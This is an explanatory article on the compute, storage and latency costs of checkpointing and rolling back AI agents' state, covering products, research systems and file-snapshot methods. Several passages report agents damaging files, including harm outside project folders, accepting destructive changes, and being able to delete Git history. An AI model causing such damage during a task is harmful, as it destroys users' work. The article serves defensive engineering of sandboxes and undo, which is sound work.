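# The compute, storage and latency cost of checkpointing and rollback for AI agents

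## What an agent changes and what it costs to be able to undo it

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools that act on a computer, such as a shell that runs commands, a file editor, and connections to databases, mail and other services. Unlike a chatbot, it can mistakenly delete a directory or enter a wrong price in a live database. Checkpointing saves a system's state at intervals, and rollback returns the system to a saved state when something goes wrong. Cloud operators used this technique to recover from crashes and to move running programs between machines long before agents existed. Agents make it harder because they change many kinds of state at once and may do so every few seconds.

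### One turn of a coding agent

The harness is the program that calls the model and runs its tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions and the conversation so far and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to run a tool, such as a shell command. After running a tool, the harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

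A turn is one round of that loop, in which the model replies, the tools run, and their results go back to the model. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in their paper on *Crab*, a system for checkpointing agents. Bolin uses it more broadly: his turn runs from the user's request to the final answer and may contain hundreds of tool calls.

Agents take many short turns. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Wu and colleagues recorded a median turn of 3.34 seconds and about 117 turns per task. Much of that time goes to the model's reply. In the median turn with Anthropic's agent Claude Code, the reply took 3.1 seconds and tools took 0.4 seconds. The model wait, the time the agent's machine sits idle while the model produces its reply, considerably affects the overhead of saving checkpoints.

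Suppose an agent is fixing how a small web shop displays its prices. In one turn, it changes five kinds of state. It installs a package that formats currencies, edits a page template, starts a web server to look at the result, corrects a price in the shop's database, and emails the owner that the price is now right.

| What happened in the turn | Kind of state | Where it lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
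| The model's requests and the tools' outputs | Conversation | The harness's record of messages |
| Package installed, template edited | Files | The disk of the agent's machine |
| Web server started | Running programs | Memory, open files and network connections |
| Price corrected | Remote data | A database outside the agent's machine |
| Email sent | Effects on people and third parties | The owner's inbox, and whatever the owner does next |

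Files and running programs usually sit inside a sandbox, the isolated container or virtual machine where the agent's commands run. The sandbox limits the damage a bad command can do. A checkpoint can copy everything inside it, but not the database or the inbox, which are outside. The sandbox can also cover less than a user might assume. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from outside providers have to enforce their own limits.

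### Why deleting the last messages undoes so little

Suppose the agent typed the new price with the decimal point in the wrong place. The fix that uses the fewest resources is to delete the last few messages and let the model try again. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a complete undo for early text-only tasks, such as answering questions from documents. But a coding agent runs commands that delete files, install packages and rewrite text in place, and those changes stay on disk after the messages are deleted.

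In the web shop example, deleting the messages leaves the package installed, the template edited, the server running, the price wrong and the email in the owner's inbox. The model now works from a conversation in which none of this happened. It may start a second server and find the network port occupied. If a deleted turn appended a line to a file, the new attempt will append it again.

The opposite mismatch, in which the conversation survives but the machine's state is lost, does comparable harm. Wu and colleagues took 50 Terminal-Bench tasks that an agent could solve, injected one failure at a random point in each, and restored only the conversation. When they replayed the recorded actions, 6% of the tasks still succeeded. With a live model, which could detect what was missing and try to rebuild it, 28% did. Terminal-Bench is a severe test because it checks the state of the whole machine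 at the end. But in a separate replay on SWE-bench, which checks only the final code patch, restoring the conversation alone still gave correct results in only 9% of runs.

Commercial tools treat the conversation and the files separately. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a menu for restoring the code, the conversation, or both. Restoring the code undoes only edits that Claude made with its file-editing tools, not changes made by shell commands. In the web shop, it would bring back the old template but leave the package installed if the agent had installed it from the shell. Anthropic's developer page *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* warns that rewinding files leaves the conversation intact. The model can then still see an edit in the conversation that has been undone in the files.

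*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores local and remote state together. According to the paper, keeping old messages after a rollback can mislead the agent, but discarding them removes the evidence of what failed. The system therefore keeps the messages and appends a notice that a rollback took place, with a description of the restored state and of earlier attempts from that point.

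Restoring the sandbox does not restore the database. Guo and colleagues give the example of a data-cleaning agent that updates remote records and writes a local report of its changes. Reverting the files removes the report but leaves the updates in place. If the database can't be returned to an earlier version, someone has to perform a compensating action, meaning one that counteracts an earlier action, such as writing the old price back in the web shop or refunding a payment.

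The email is the hardest to undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a recovery scheme for agents that operate graphical interfaces, classes a cancellation message after a mistaken notification as compensation. The second message corrects the record, but the owner has still read the first one and may have acted on it. Actions that affect third parties can be similarly hard to undo. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that reverting a local file does not withdraw a software release, and that cancelling a tool call does not remove data that somebody has already copied. The useful precautions for such actions are taken beforehand. One is a dry run, in which the service checks and reports what an action would do without doing it. Another is a trial in a shadow environment, which is a separate copy of the real one.

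### Snapshots, checkpoints, restores and forks

A snapshot is a stored point-in-time copy of one kind of state, such as a file system, a disk or a virtual machine's memory. A checkpoint is a saved point to which the agent's run can return, and it consists of one or more matching snapshots. The snapshots have to match because restoring only part of the state can leave it inconsistent with the rest. If a restore takes the files back ten minutes but leaves the web server running, the server's memory still holds the contents of files that are no longer on the disk. Restoring the server but not the files causes the reverse error. Dong and colleagues argue that a sandbox has to save and restore files together with process state, which consists of a program's memory, open files and connections.

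Restoring, or rolling back, returns the environment to an earlier checkpoint. Forking starts a separate copy of the environment from a checkpoint and leaves the original intact, so two attempts can proceed side by side. The field uses these terms loosely, and what a checkpoint contains varies between systems. A Claude Code checkpoint covers tracked file edits and the conversation, while a snapshot in PLANARIAN covers files, processes and a position in the record of remote calls.

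Two techniques keep the copies small. Copy-on-write lets copies share their unchanged data and duplicates a piece only when a program modifies it. An incremental checkpoint stores only what changed since the previous one. Both suit agents because each step tends to change little. In searches for bug fixes, Dong and colleagues found that a step changed an average of about 0.005% of the file system and 12.2% of process memory.

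### Six kinds of cost

A single figure for "overhead" can hide very different things, so it helps to keep these apart:

- Time to save. The system has to hold the state still for at least part of the copy, or the parts will not match.
- Time to restore. The agent can do nothing useful in the sandbox until the earlier state is back.
- Slower running between saves. Guo and colleagues intercept database calls so that they can reverse them later, which made each call take 1.3 times as long. Database calls were such a small part of the task that this added less than 0.3% to the total time.
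- Processor time and memory. DeltaBox keeps frozen copies of the agent's process in memory for quick restores. With no limit on their number, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints.
- Storage. This cost depends on how long the copies stay as well as on their size. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints of a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.
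- Repeated work. Everything since the last checkpoint has to happen again, with new model calls if the harness kept no record of the old replies. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, one crash per task and a restart from the beginning stretched completion times by up to 1.67 times.

The last item pulls against the others. Saving less often reduces most of the other costs and raises the amount of work at risk.

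Time to save needs one more distinction. The raw cost of a checkpoint is the time it takes to make. The exposed delay is the part of that time for which the agent actually has to wait. The sandbox is idle during the model wait, so a system can start saving the moment the harness sends its request to the model. In *Crab* the reply, if it arrives early, waits until the checkpoint is complete. Take a checkpoint that needs 0.7 seconds:

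- The model replies after 3.0 seconds: raw cost 0.7 seconds, exposed delay zero.
- The model replies after 0.5 seconds: raw cost 0.7 seconds, exposed delay 0.2 seconds.

If saving starts immediately, the exposed delay is max(0, checkpoint time − model wait). A DeltaBox checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds, and Dong and colleagues report an exposed delay of zero. For comparison, they ran a more conventional combination of tools, which delayed the agent by 91.1 milliseconds per checkpoint even though saving overlapped with the model wait.

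Checkpoint work hidden behind a model call still uses the host's processor and disk, which other sandboxes may need. Wu and colleagues found that the 95th-percentile exposed delay rose from 0.00% of task time with 16 sandboxes on a host to 0.44% with 64 and 3.65% with 96. The work also can't be hidden when the harness sends several tool calls in a row with no model call between them, as happened in some of the database tasks that Guo and colleagues ran. A restore usually can't be hidden either, because the next step cannot begin until it finishes.

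### Who needs undo

The most familiar use of checkpoints is recovering from crashes. The system saves often and rarely restores. When it does restore, it uses the latest good checkpoint, so older ones have little value. It is most important that each save takes little compute, storage and time, because nearly all of them go unused. On cheap cloud machines that the provider may reclaim at short notice, the system can instead wait for the warning, save once, and restore on another machine.

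A user may not notice a mistake until an hour later, so the system has to keep many earlier checkpoints and make them easy to tell apart. Users can tolerate a restore that takes a few seconds. A bigger worry is that a plain rollback also erases good work done since the mistake. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a study that sorts agents' tool calls by how reversible they are, requires five things for a claim that restoration is possible: the relevant prior state, the authority to restore it, a verified recovery path, protection for later work, and a boundary that excludes irreversible effects.

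The agent can also request a rollback itself. Wu and colleagues estimated how much time a one-second restore would have saved in two successful runs where the model had spent many steps cleaning up after its own errors. In one run, where a program that would not terminate kept a network port occupied, the time would have fallen from 434 to 307 seconds. In the other, the saving would have been about 3%. The estimates come from edited recordings of only two runs, so they show that the benefit varies but are weak evidence of its average size.

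Tree search backtracks often by design. The harness has the model try several next steps from the same point, tests the results, and returns to whichever earlier point looks most promising. In the searches that Dong and colleagues ran on SWE-bench, 30 rounds involved an average of 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores. Because the search may return to almost any earlier point, keeping only the latest checkpoint is not enough. The search also restores a checkpoint in nearly every round, so restore time matters much more than it does when recovering from a rare crash. On two existing sandbox systems that copy whole virtual machines, saving and restoring took 41.5% and 46.3% of the running time.

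Training runs need many copies of one state. In reinforcement learning, a method that improves a model by scoring its attempts at tasks, each training step may start tens or even hundreds of attempts from the same prepared environment. The important operation is the fork, and the expensive thing waiting for it is the set of graphics processors (GPUs) that run and train the model. If generation and training must wait until all the sandboxes exist, the share of time in which the GPUs do useful work is

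U = (T_gen + T_train) / (T_sandbox + T_gen + T_train),

where T_sandbox is the time to create the copies, T_gen the time to generate the attempts and T_train the time to update the model. From measured values for 16 and 64 copies, Dong and colleagues calculated a share of 95–97% with DeltaBox and between 47% and 67% with the two virtual-machine systems. Some training methods also branch from the middle of an attempt, and there a fork saves model calls as well as time, because the copies do not have to repeat the steps they share. Wu and colleagues measured 40% to 64% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes, when they forked one to five branches this way.

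## Deciding how much of the agent's state to save

An engineer adding checkpoints to an agent has to decide what to save before choosing tools. Leaving remote services aside, the usual options are to save the conversation alone, the conversation and the files, or both plus the running programs. The conversation is text that the harness keeps anyway, so saving it takes almost no resources. Wu and colleagues found that most file snapshots took 20 to 100 milliseconds, while saving running programs took 700 milliseconds to a second because it means copying their memory. The choice therefore depends on how often the smaller checkpoints fail, and on whether anyone can predict when they will.

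### What current products save

Claude Code takes a checkpoint before each user prompt. One prompt can set off hundreds of turns, so a user who wants to undo only the last few minutes of a long run may find no checkpoint that recent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code tracks edits made with its Write, Edit and NotebookEdit tools, but not changes made from the shell. Rewinding usually doesn't restore edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a job. It normally misses changes that the user or another session makes at the same time, unless they affect the same files. It also skips symbolic and hard links, which give one file several names or locations. Some package managers fill project folders with these links. Anthropic advises users to keep using version control such as Git for permanent history.

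LangGraph is a framework for building agents as graphs. The developer writes each step as a node and declares the data that the nodes pass along. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, LangGraph saves that data after each super-step, a round in which all the nodes that are due run, possibly in parallel. If one parallel node fails, LangGraph keeps the results of the others and doesn't rerun them when it resumes. The saved data does not include files that a node changed on disk or programs that it started. When a developer replays a run from an older checkpoint, every later node runs again, including any model calls and requests to outside services, so a node that charged a customer could charge them again.

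LangGraph also lets the developer choose when to write checkpoints to storage. In "sync" mode, it writes each checkpoint before the next step starts. In "async" mode, it writes while the next step runs, with a small risk that a crash prevents the write. In "exit" mode, it writes only when the run ends or stops for human input, so a crash midway loses all progress since the run started or last resumed.

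E2B, a company that provides sandboxes for agents, offers two kinds of snapshot. The default saves files and memory, so programs continue from where they were. A files-only snapshot is smaller and faster to take, but the sandbox has to reboot from it. E2B tells users to expect the boot to take several seconds and to restart any services afterward. Taking a full snapshot briefly pauses the sandbox, which E2B says drops all active connections, including terminals and command streams, so the harness has to reconnect. Full snapshots also take longer as memory grows. E2B's *Sandbox persistence* gives about 4 seconds per GiB of memory to pause a sandbox and about 1 second to resume it.

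| Product | Conversation | Files | Running programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Yes | Edits by three tracked tools, with exceptions | No |
| LangGraph | Yes, if it is part of the declared data | No | No |
| E2B, files only | Only if the harness stores it in the sandbox | Yes | No |
| E2B, full | Only if the harness keeps it in the sandbox | Yes | Yes, but connections drop |

None of these products restores remote data. Guo and colleagues compared nine existing systems and found none that covered both running programs and remote services. The four sandbox systems in the comparison saved files and programs. Three others could reverse at least some remote effects but did not save running programs.

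### How often a partial restore fails

The main evaluation in *Crab* provides the best evidence on what happens when a restore leaves something out. It tested three agents: Claude Code and iFlow-cli on Terminal-Bench, and SWE-agent on SWE-bench. For each agent, Wu and colleagues sampled 100 tasks that it could solve when nothing went wrong, and recorded every model reply and tool call. They then replayed the recordings with one crash at a random point in each task, and restored the sandbox in different ways. Because the tasks were solvable and the model's replies were fixed, a failure can be attributed to the restore rather than the model.

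| Agent and benchmark | Conversation only | Conversation and files | Running programs too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | 13% | 28% | 100% |
| iFlow-cli, Terminal-Bench | 8% | 42% | 100% |
| SWE-agent, SWE-bench | 9% | 100% | 100% |

The middle column differs so much because SWE-bench checks only the final patch, which is a change to files, and SWE-agent rarely started programs that had to keep running. Terminal-Bench checks the whole sandbox, where a missing program can be enough to fail a task. One of its tasks is to boot a virtual machine so that it answers a network connection with a login prompt. If a crash comes after the boot, a files-only restore brings back the disk image, but nothing is listening on the network port.

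Only 8% of Claude Code's turns changed the running programs, yet leaving programs out of the restore made 72% of its tasks fail. This is probably because tasks can need a program long after it starts. A server started in turn 10 may be needed in every later turn and in the final test, so a crash at almost any point after turn 10 loses something the task needs.

Replay is a harsh test because a recorded model can't repair its environment. In the smaller pilot of 50 tasks, a live model succeeded more often than replay when Wu and colleagues restored only the conversation. But when they restored the files as well, the live model succeeded on 34% of tasks, against 48% under replay. The live model solved all 50 tasks when it restarted from the beginning, so ordinary variation in its replies doesn't explain the drop. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the agent noticing that something is missing,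 trying to fix it, and taking the run further off course. With the live model, restoring both the files and the conversation rescued 17 tasks and restoring the conversation alone rescued 14, which is too small a difference to draw conclusions from. The pilot also used only one model, and a stronger one might repair its environment better.

These percentages apply when the sandbox is lost, for example because a cloud machine failed. Claude Code was one of the agents, but the percentages don't measure its own rewind menu. On a user's laptop, the disk normally survives a crash, and the more common problem is that a rewind leaves in place changes it should have undone.

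### When files and conversation are enough

The SWE-bench result suggests a rule: skip the programs if nothing later depends on them. Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, turn this into explicit conditions. Their system saves memory on a crowded host by shutting down idle sandboxes and rebuilding them from files when the agent needs them again. It may do this only between actions, and only if three things hold:

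- The completed action has stored its logical state outside the sandbox's memory.
- No live process or connection is the only holder of something the agent still needs. A persistent shell or a background service fails this condition.
- The files needed to rebuild the same environment are in durable storage.

Fixed checks in the program determine whether the conditions hold, without using a language model. The controller stops sending the sandbox new actions while it prepares the shutdown, and completes the shutdown only after committing a validated record that links the agent's state, the file versions and the configuration. If any check fails, or the system encounters a kind of execution it doesn't support, the sandbox keeps running. Engineers call this failing closed. It suits the problem because keeping a sandbox running unnecessarily uses extra memory, whereas shutting it down at the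 wrong time breaks the task. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to recognise safe moments for shutdown in arbitrary programs, so the approach works only for agents whose actions fit the contract.

In the web shop example, TenonAgent could shut the sandbox down after the agent edits the page template. Once the web server has started and a later step needs it, the sandbox has to keep running.

Saving only files also moves work from the save to the restore. Dong and colleagues measured a method that copies the files back, restarts the agent and repeats its earlier actions. A restore took 14.2 seconds, with 4% of that time spent copying files, 45% restarting the agent and reloading its indexes, and 51% repeating the earlier actions. This delay adds up in a tree search that restores in nearly every round, though an operator who restores once a week can ignore it.

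An agent that works in one continuous shell session sets a current directory, exports variables, activates a programming environment and starts background jobs. Later commands rely on this state, which is easy to overlook when deciding what to save. DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory that builds a checkpointing system called Waypoint, points out that saving a container's files as a new image keeps installed packages and edits but loses the shell state. Copying the shell's memory is not enough either, because an interactive shell depends on its terminal device, which must also survive the restore.

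DAPLab compared its own system, Waypoint, with other ways of saving state by running the same tree search on Terminal-Bench. Saving only files did about as well as running the agent 20 times from scratch and keeping the best attempt, which solved under 30% of tasks in more than two hours. Saving files and process memory but not the terminal session did worse. Waypoint, which saves all three, matched the accuracy of the 20 attempts in under 10 minutes and eventually exceeded it. The version without the terminal session also had slower checkpoints, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much the terminal matters. But it suggests that saving more kinds of state can make results worse if the set is still incomplete.

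### Working out what a turn changed

An engineer can vary how much of the state is saved from turn to turn. If the system could detect what each turn changed, it could save only the files after some turns, everything after others, and nothing after the rest. The obvious way to detect this is to check which tool the agent used, since reading a file changes nothing but writing one changes the disk.

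This doesn't work for shell commands, which made up 60.4% of tool calls in the Terminal-Bench recordings of Wu and colleagues. A command that runs a Python script may print a number, rewrite a directory or start a server, and the tool call looks the same each time. The text of a command rarely indicates its effects. Of 12,483 shell commands, 5.3% redirected output, usually a sign of writing to a file, and 1.0% explicitly started a background job. Another 16.2% used pipes, which pass one program's output to another and don't necessarily change anything.

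*Crab* therefore ignores the command and watches its effects on the operating system. Its inspector works as follows:

1. A small monitoring program in the Linux kernel records each operation that creates, deletes, renames or writes a file in the sandbox.
2. The inspector checks whether processes have appeared or disappeared since the last checkpoint. For those still running, it reads marks that the kernel keeps on each page of memory the process has written to.
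3. When the harness sends its next request to the model, the turn is over, and the inspector works out the net change since the last checkpoint. A temporary file that the turn created and deleted doesn't count, and neither does a process that started and finished.
4. Crab saves nothing, the files, the programs, or both, depending on what changed. After a completed save, the inspector clears its records and starts again.

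A shell starts a short-lived process for nearly every command, so without the net-change rule, almost every turn would appear to change the running programs.

Crab skipped most checkpoints. For Claude Code on Terminal-Bench, 87% of turns needed no checkpoint, 5% needed only the files saved, and 8% needed everything saved. For iFlow-cli, the shares were 70%, 25% and 5%. For SWE-agent, 75% of turns needed no checkpoint, and nearly all the others needed only the files saved. All three agents still recovered correctly from a crash in every task, and Crab kept task time within 1.9% of a run with no crashes or checkpoints.

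To check the inspector, Wu and colleagues hand-labelled 2,063 turns from 100 iFlow-cli tasks. Files had changed in 575 of them. The inspector flagged all 575 and another 34 where no files had changed, a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. These false alarms arise because it tracks whole files and not their contents, so a turn that adds text to a file and then removes it still counts as a change. The inspector also identified all 99 turns that changed running programs, with no false alarms.

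A miss is much more harmful than a false alarm. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary file snapshot, which takes tens of milliseconds and usually fits inside the model wait. A miss would make Crab skip a necessary save, and nobody would notice until a restore, when the sandbox would come back without a package or server that the agent expects, much as in the files-only experiments. Wu and colleagues found no misses, but they had a small sample of 99 program changes. If turns are treated as independent, the usual statistical rule for zero events makes this result compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. All the labelled turns also came from one agent on one benchmark.

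The inspector detects changes only inside the sandbox. When the web shop agent corrects a price in the remote database, it may not change any local file or lasting process, in which case Crab would skip the checkpoint. A harness that needs to undo such changes has to record them separately.

Daytona, a sandbox provider, says it is adapting Crab's method in research projects on large numbers of agent runs. It cautions that the published figures come from the paper's test environment, not Daytona's production system, so Crab's results have not yet been confirmed at commercial scale.

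### When files and memory come from different moments

A checkpoint whose parts are saved separately may combine snapshots of different ages. This is generally safe with Crab. If a turn changes only files, Crab pairs the new file snapshot with the latest program snapshot, which still matches because the programs haven't changed. Crab restores from a checkpoint only if all its parts are complete, and it treats an interrupted save as failed.

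Engineers who assemble their own system have to keep the saved memory and disk consistent themselves. Dong and colleagues note that tools for saving virtual machines or processes capture memory without synchronizing it with the disk, which needs a separate snapshot. If the machine keeps running between the two saves, its memory and disk won't match after a restore.

Crab makes one deliberate exception to its matching rule by leaving the agent's own process out of its tracking. In these experiments, Claude Code and iFlow-cli ran inside the sandbox, and their memory changed every turn as the conversation grew. If the inspector counted those changes, nearly every turn would need a resource-intensive program save. Because of this exception, a restored agent's state can be older than the files around it.

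Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two commands. The agent writes the line "a" to a file and, in turn 3, appends the line "b". The latest checkpoint holds the files from after turn 3 but the agent's memory from after turn 2. When the sandbox crashes and Crab restores it, the file correctly contains "a" and "b", but the agent has no memory of turn 3. It therefore appends "b" again, and the file reads "a", "b", "b".

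Crab fixes this by fast-forwarding the agent. All the agent's requests to the model pass through a proxy, which keeps a copy of each request and reply. When the restored agent repeats a request, the proxy returns a synthetic reply built from this history without contacting the model, so there is no charge for a new call. The proxy doesn't reuse the original reply because that would make the harness repeat commands it has already run, including the append command. This continues until the agent has caught up with the files.

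When the agent runs outside the sandbox, as SWE-agent did, a crash causes the reverse problem. The agent is waiting for a command to finish, but the restored sandbox has no record of that command. Crab logs each command before passing it on, so it can reissue the unfinished one and return the result as if there had been no crash. This is safe for files and programs, because the restore returned them to their state before the command began. It is less safe if the command had already sent something to an outside service, which would then receive it twice.

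If the model's replies weren't saved, the harness has to call the model again, and the model may word its request to an outside service slightly differently. The service then treats it as a new request instead of a repeat, which the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) identifies as a source of duplicate payments and restored permissions. The survey's remedy is to record irreversible effects and replay the recorded result. Such protection is probably rare, since only 27 of the 435 works in the survey expose any rollback mechanism.

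After a crash, the harness can use stored replies to continue the same run. When a user rolls back because the agent made a mistake, the harness can use them only up to the chosen checkpoint. From there it needs new model calls, because replaying the later replies would put the mistake back into the agent's history.

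## Saving and restoring files

Any checkpoint that saves more than the conversation needs a file snapshot. Leaving the old data in place and writing later changes elsewhere is faster than copying the data, and can cut the time for a save from seconds to less than a tenth of a millisecond.

The times below come from a comparison by Dong and colleagues. The first four rows give broad ranges, and the last gives averages they measured for DeltaFS, the file system in DeltaBox.

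| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Cost of a save grows with | What it often misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directory copy | 100 ms–10 s | 100 ms–10 s | Size of the directory | Everything outside the directory |
| Git worktree | 100 ms–1 s | 100 ms–1 s | Number of files | Ignored files, installed packages, everything outside the repository |
| Container commit | 50 ms–10 s | 1–10 s | Data written since the container started | Folders mounted from the host |
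| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s | Recent writes that have not reached the disk | Files on other volumes |
| DeltaFS layer switch | 0.07 ms | 0.19 ms | Almost nothing | Files outside the task's repository |

None of these methods saves running programs.

### Copying the directory

The simplest method is to copy the project folder before a risky command and copy it back if something goes wrong. The copy includes hidden files and any packages installed inside the folder, but not packages installed for the whole system. Copying takes the same amount of time however much the agent has changed.

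Making a full copy is fast enough for a small project. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) timed several tools on the same 78 MB directory tree of 1,000 files. A full copy took 33 milliseconds on Btrfs and 42.5 milliseconds on ext4, two Linux file systems, and 205 milliseconds on a Mac.

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, built a sandbox around directory copies. It sorts commands before running them:

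- Commands on an approved list, such as listing a folder, run without a snapshot.
- Commands on a blocklist, such as erasing the whole disk, don't run at all.
- Before other commands that may change something, such as a package installation, the sandbox copies the workspace. If the command ends with an error code, the sandbox puts the old files back. Otherwise it discards the copy.

Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, mainly because the sandbox had to duplicate a 250 MB workspace. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but these two times imply 39%. The prototype ran on ZFS, a file system with fast built-in snapshots, but made ordinary file copies instead of using snapshots so that it would also work on other file systems.

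Every rollback in Yan's test succeeded, but the test had only ten scenarios and the model had about 26 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A more basic weakness is that the sandbox relies on the error code to detect failures. If a script deletes the wrong folder and ends normally, the sandbox treats it as a success and discards the only copy that could have undone the damage.

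Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, tested commands that do hidden damage of this kind. Their file system, YoloFS, takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. In each of 11 tasks, a routine command also did something destructive, such as a code checker that deleted source files. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and restored the files in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as part of the job, but the user could still reject them because YoloFS doesn't change the real files until the user approves. Without YoloFS, Claude Code recognised the danger in only one task. The projects had just 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was probably easier to spot than in a large repository.

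### Git commits and worktrees

Git is a version-control program that records a project's history. A commit stores a version of the files that Git tracks, and a worktree is an additional working folder that shares the same history. According to Dong and colleagues, the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands use Git to reset the project inside the sandbox.

Git is convenient because most projects already use it, but it wasn't designed to record everything an agent does. Developers normally tell it to ignore installed packages, build output and files containing passwords, so a Git reset would leave the web shop's currency package on the disk. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder called `.git`, which the agent can delete or overwrite. A harness that relies on Git should keep a copy of the history where the agent can't change it.

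Zhong and colleagues also studied public reports of agents misusing files, which give some idea of how much these gaps matter. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose scope was known, 42% involved harm outside the project folder, where Git would not help. Of the cases whose outcome was known, 31% were easy to recover from, for example with Git, and 40% were at least partly unrecoverable. Some of the unrecoverable cases involved uncommitted work. People are more likely to report serious accidents, so these percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm.

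Git also has no clear speed advantage over copying. In Zhao's test on Linux, creating a worktree took 57 to 64 milliseconds, longer than a full copy of the files on the same file system. A commit after a small edit stores much less than a full copy, but Git still has to search the project for changes. It speeds up this search by skipping files whose size and modification time are unchanged. Zhao's own system, Aegis OS, originally read every file, which took 542 milliseconds for 1,000 files. Using the same shortcut as Git reduced this to 7 milliseconds.

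### Committing a container layer

A container's disk is a stack of read-only layers with a writable layer on top that holds every change since the container started. Docker's commit command saves this writable layer as part of a new image. The image includes files that Git would ignore and packages installed system-wide. It doesn't include folders mounted from the host, so a harness that mounts the project this way has to save it separately.

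Commit time grows with the size of the writable layer. If the agent downloads a 2 GB dataset early in a task, each later commit from the same container saves the dataset again. To restore, the harness starts a new container from the saved image. This takes 1 to 10 seconds and ends all the programs in the old container.

Restoring on another machine may also mean unpacking an archive, which can be slow when many sandboxes do it at once. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a paper on infrastructure for training agents, compares two ways of giving sandboxes the same project files and tools. The test replayed recorded tool calls instead of using a live model. The whole run took 79 minutes when every sandbox unpacked its own archive and 45 minutes when the sandboxes mounted shared read-only layers. The experiment measured setup, not rollback, but a restore that starts by unpacking an archive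 involves similar work.

### Snapshots in ZFS and Btrfs

ZFS and Btrfs are copy-on-write file systems. When a program changes a file, they write the new data to an unused part of the disk and then update their record of where the file's data is. To take a snapshot, they keep the old record. The old data is already on the disk, so they don't need to copy it.

Wu and colleagues timed ZFS snapshots on a cloud server with fast local disks. They tried four workloads: modifying 100 MB, creating 1,000 small files, creating a directory tree 100 levels deep, and running 100 mixed operations at once. The snapshots took 11.8 to 21.8 milliseconds. File snapshots usually took longer in full agent runs with Crab.

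Snapshot time depends less on the total amount of data than on how much of it has not yet been written to disk. Linux holds recent writes in memory, and Btrfs has to write them to disk before it can take a snapshot. Zhao found that a Btrfs snapshot took 27.9 milliseconds just after a program had written 1,000 files, but 2.1 milliseconds for 10,000 files that were already on disk. An agent that has just installed a large package will therefore wait longer for its snapshot.

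These snapshots cover a whole volume, or a part of one that the administrator has set up in advance. This works well if each sandbox has its own volume, because the snapshot then includes packages and ignored files. On a laptop, the user may be editing files in the same volume, and Zhong and colleagues warn that rolling it back can erase the user's work along with the agent's. A ZFS rollback also discards everything after the chosen snapshot, so a tree search that may need those later states should clone the snapshot instead. A user whose files are on another file system must first move them to ZFS or Btrfs.

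Reflinks apply the same idea to individual files. A reflinked copy shares its data with the original until a program changes one of them. Btrfs, XFS (another Linux file system) and Apple's APFS support reflinks, but ext4 does not. On Btrfs, reflinks cut the time to copy Zhao's 1,000 files from 33.1 to 9.7 milliseconds. On the Mac, Aegis OS took 6.3 milliseconds to clone whole folders at once, compared with 99 milliseconds to reflink the files one by one.

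Aegis OS is fast partly because it leaves some files out of its snapshots. It skips `.git` and folders of installed packages, so it could miss the currency package in the web shop. It also leaves out the compiler's cache, which is reasonable because a rollback could otherwise discard compiled code that the agent would have to build again.

### How overlay layers work

Overlayfs, which is part of Linux, combines several folders into one view. DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026) uses it for the file part of its checkpoints. In the web shop example, saving and restoring with layers would work like this:

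1. The original files sit in read-only lower layers. The top layer is writable and starts empty.
2. The agent edits the page template. The file system copies the template from a lower layer to the top layer and changes the copy. If the agent deletes a file, the top layer gets a marker that hides the original.
3. To save, the system makes the top layer read-only and adds an empty writable layer above it.
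4. The agent edits the template again. The new version goes into the new top layer, and the version from step 2 stays intact below.
5. To restore, the system selects the stack of layers as it was at step 3 and adds an empty writable layer. The second edit disappears from view.

No file data moves in steps 3 and 5. Choosing an old stack takes about the same time whether the checkpoint is one step back or ten.

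Standard overlayfs fixes the list of layers when Linux mounts the file system. To change the list, the system has to unmount the file system and mount it again, which it can't do cleanly while programs have files open there, or even while a shell's current directory is in the project. Dong and colleagues found that stopping and restarting the agent's worker process to release its files took between 0.4 and 17 seconds, which cancels out the benefit of a fast layer switch.

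### How DeltaFS switches layers while files are open

DeltaFS is a modified version of overlayfs that can change its list of layers while programs keep running. Dong and colleagues implemented it as a kernel module for Linux 6.8, with no changes to the rest of the kernel.

Files can stay open across a save. If the web server kept writing to a log it had opened beforehand, it would alter a layer that is supposed to stay frozen. To prevent this, DeltaFS numbers each layer switch and records, for each file, which number was current when it last located that file. When a program next uses the file, DeltaFS compares the recorded number with the current one and, if they differ, finds the file again in the new stack. A read can still use a frozen layer, but DeltaFS copies the file to the new top layer before a write.

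After a restore, a program may still have a file open that did not exist at the checkpoint. DeltaFS lets the program continue with a private copy, but the file doesn't reappear in the project folder. DeltaFS keeps each old stack in memory until nothing refers to it.

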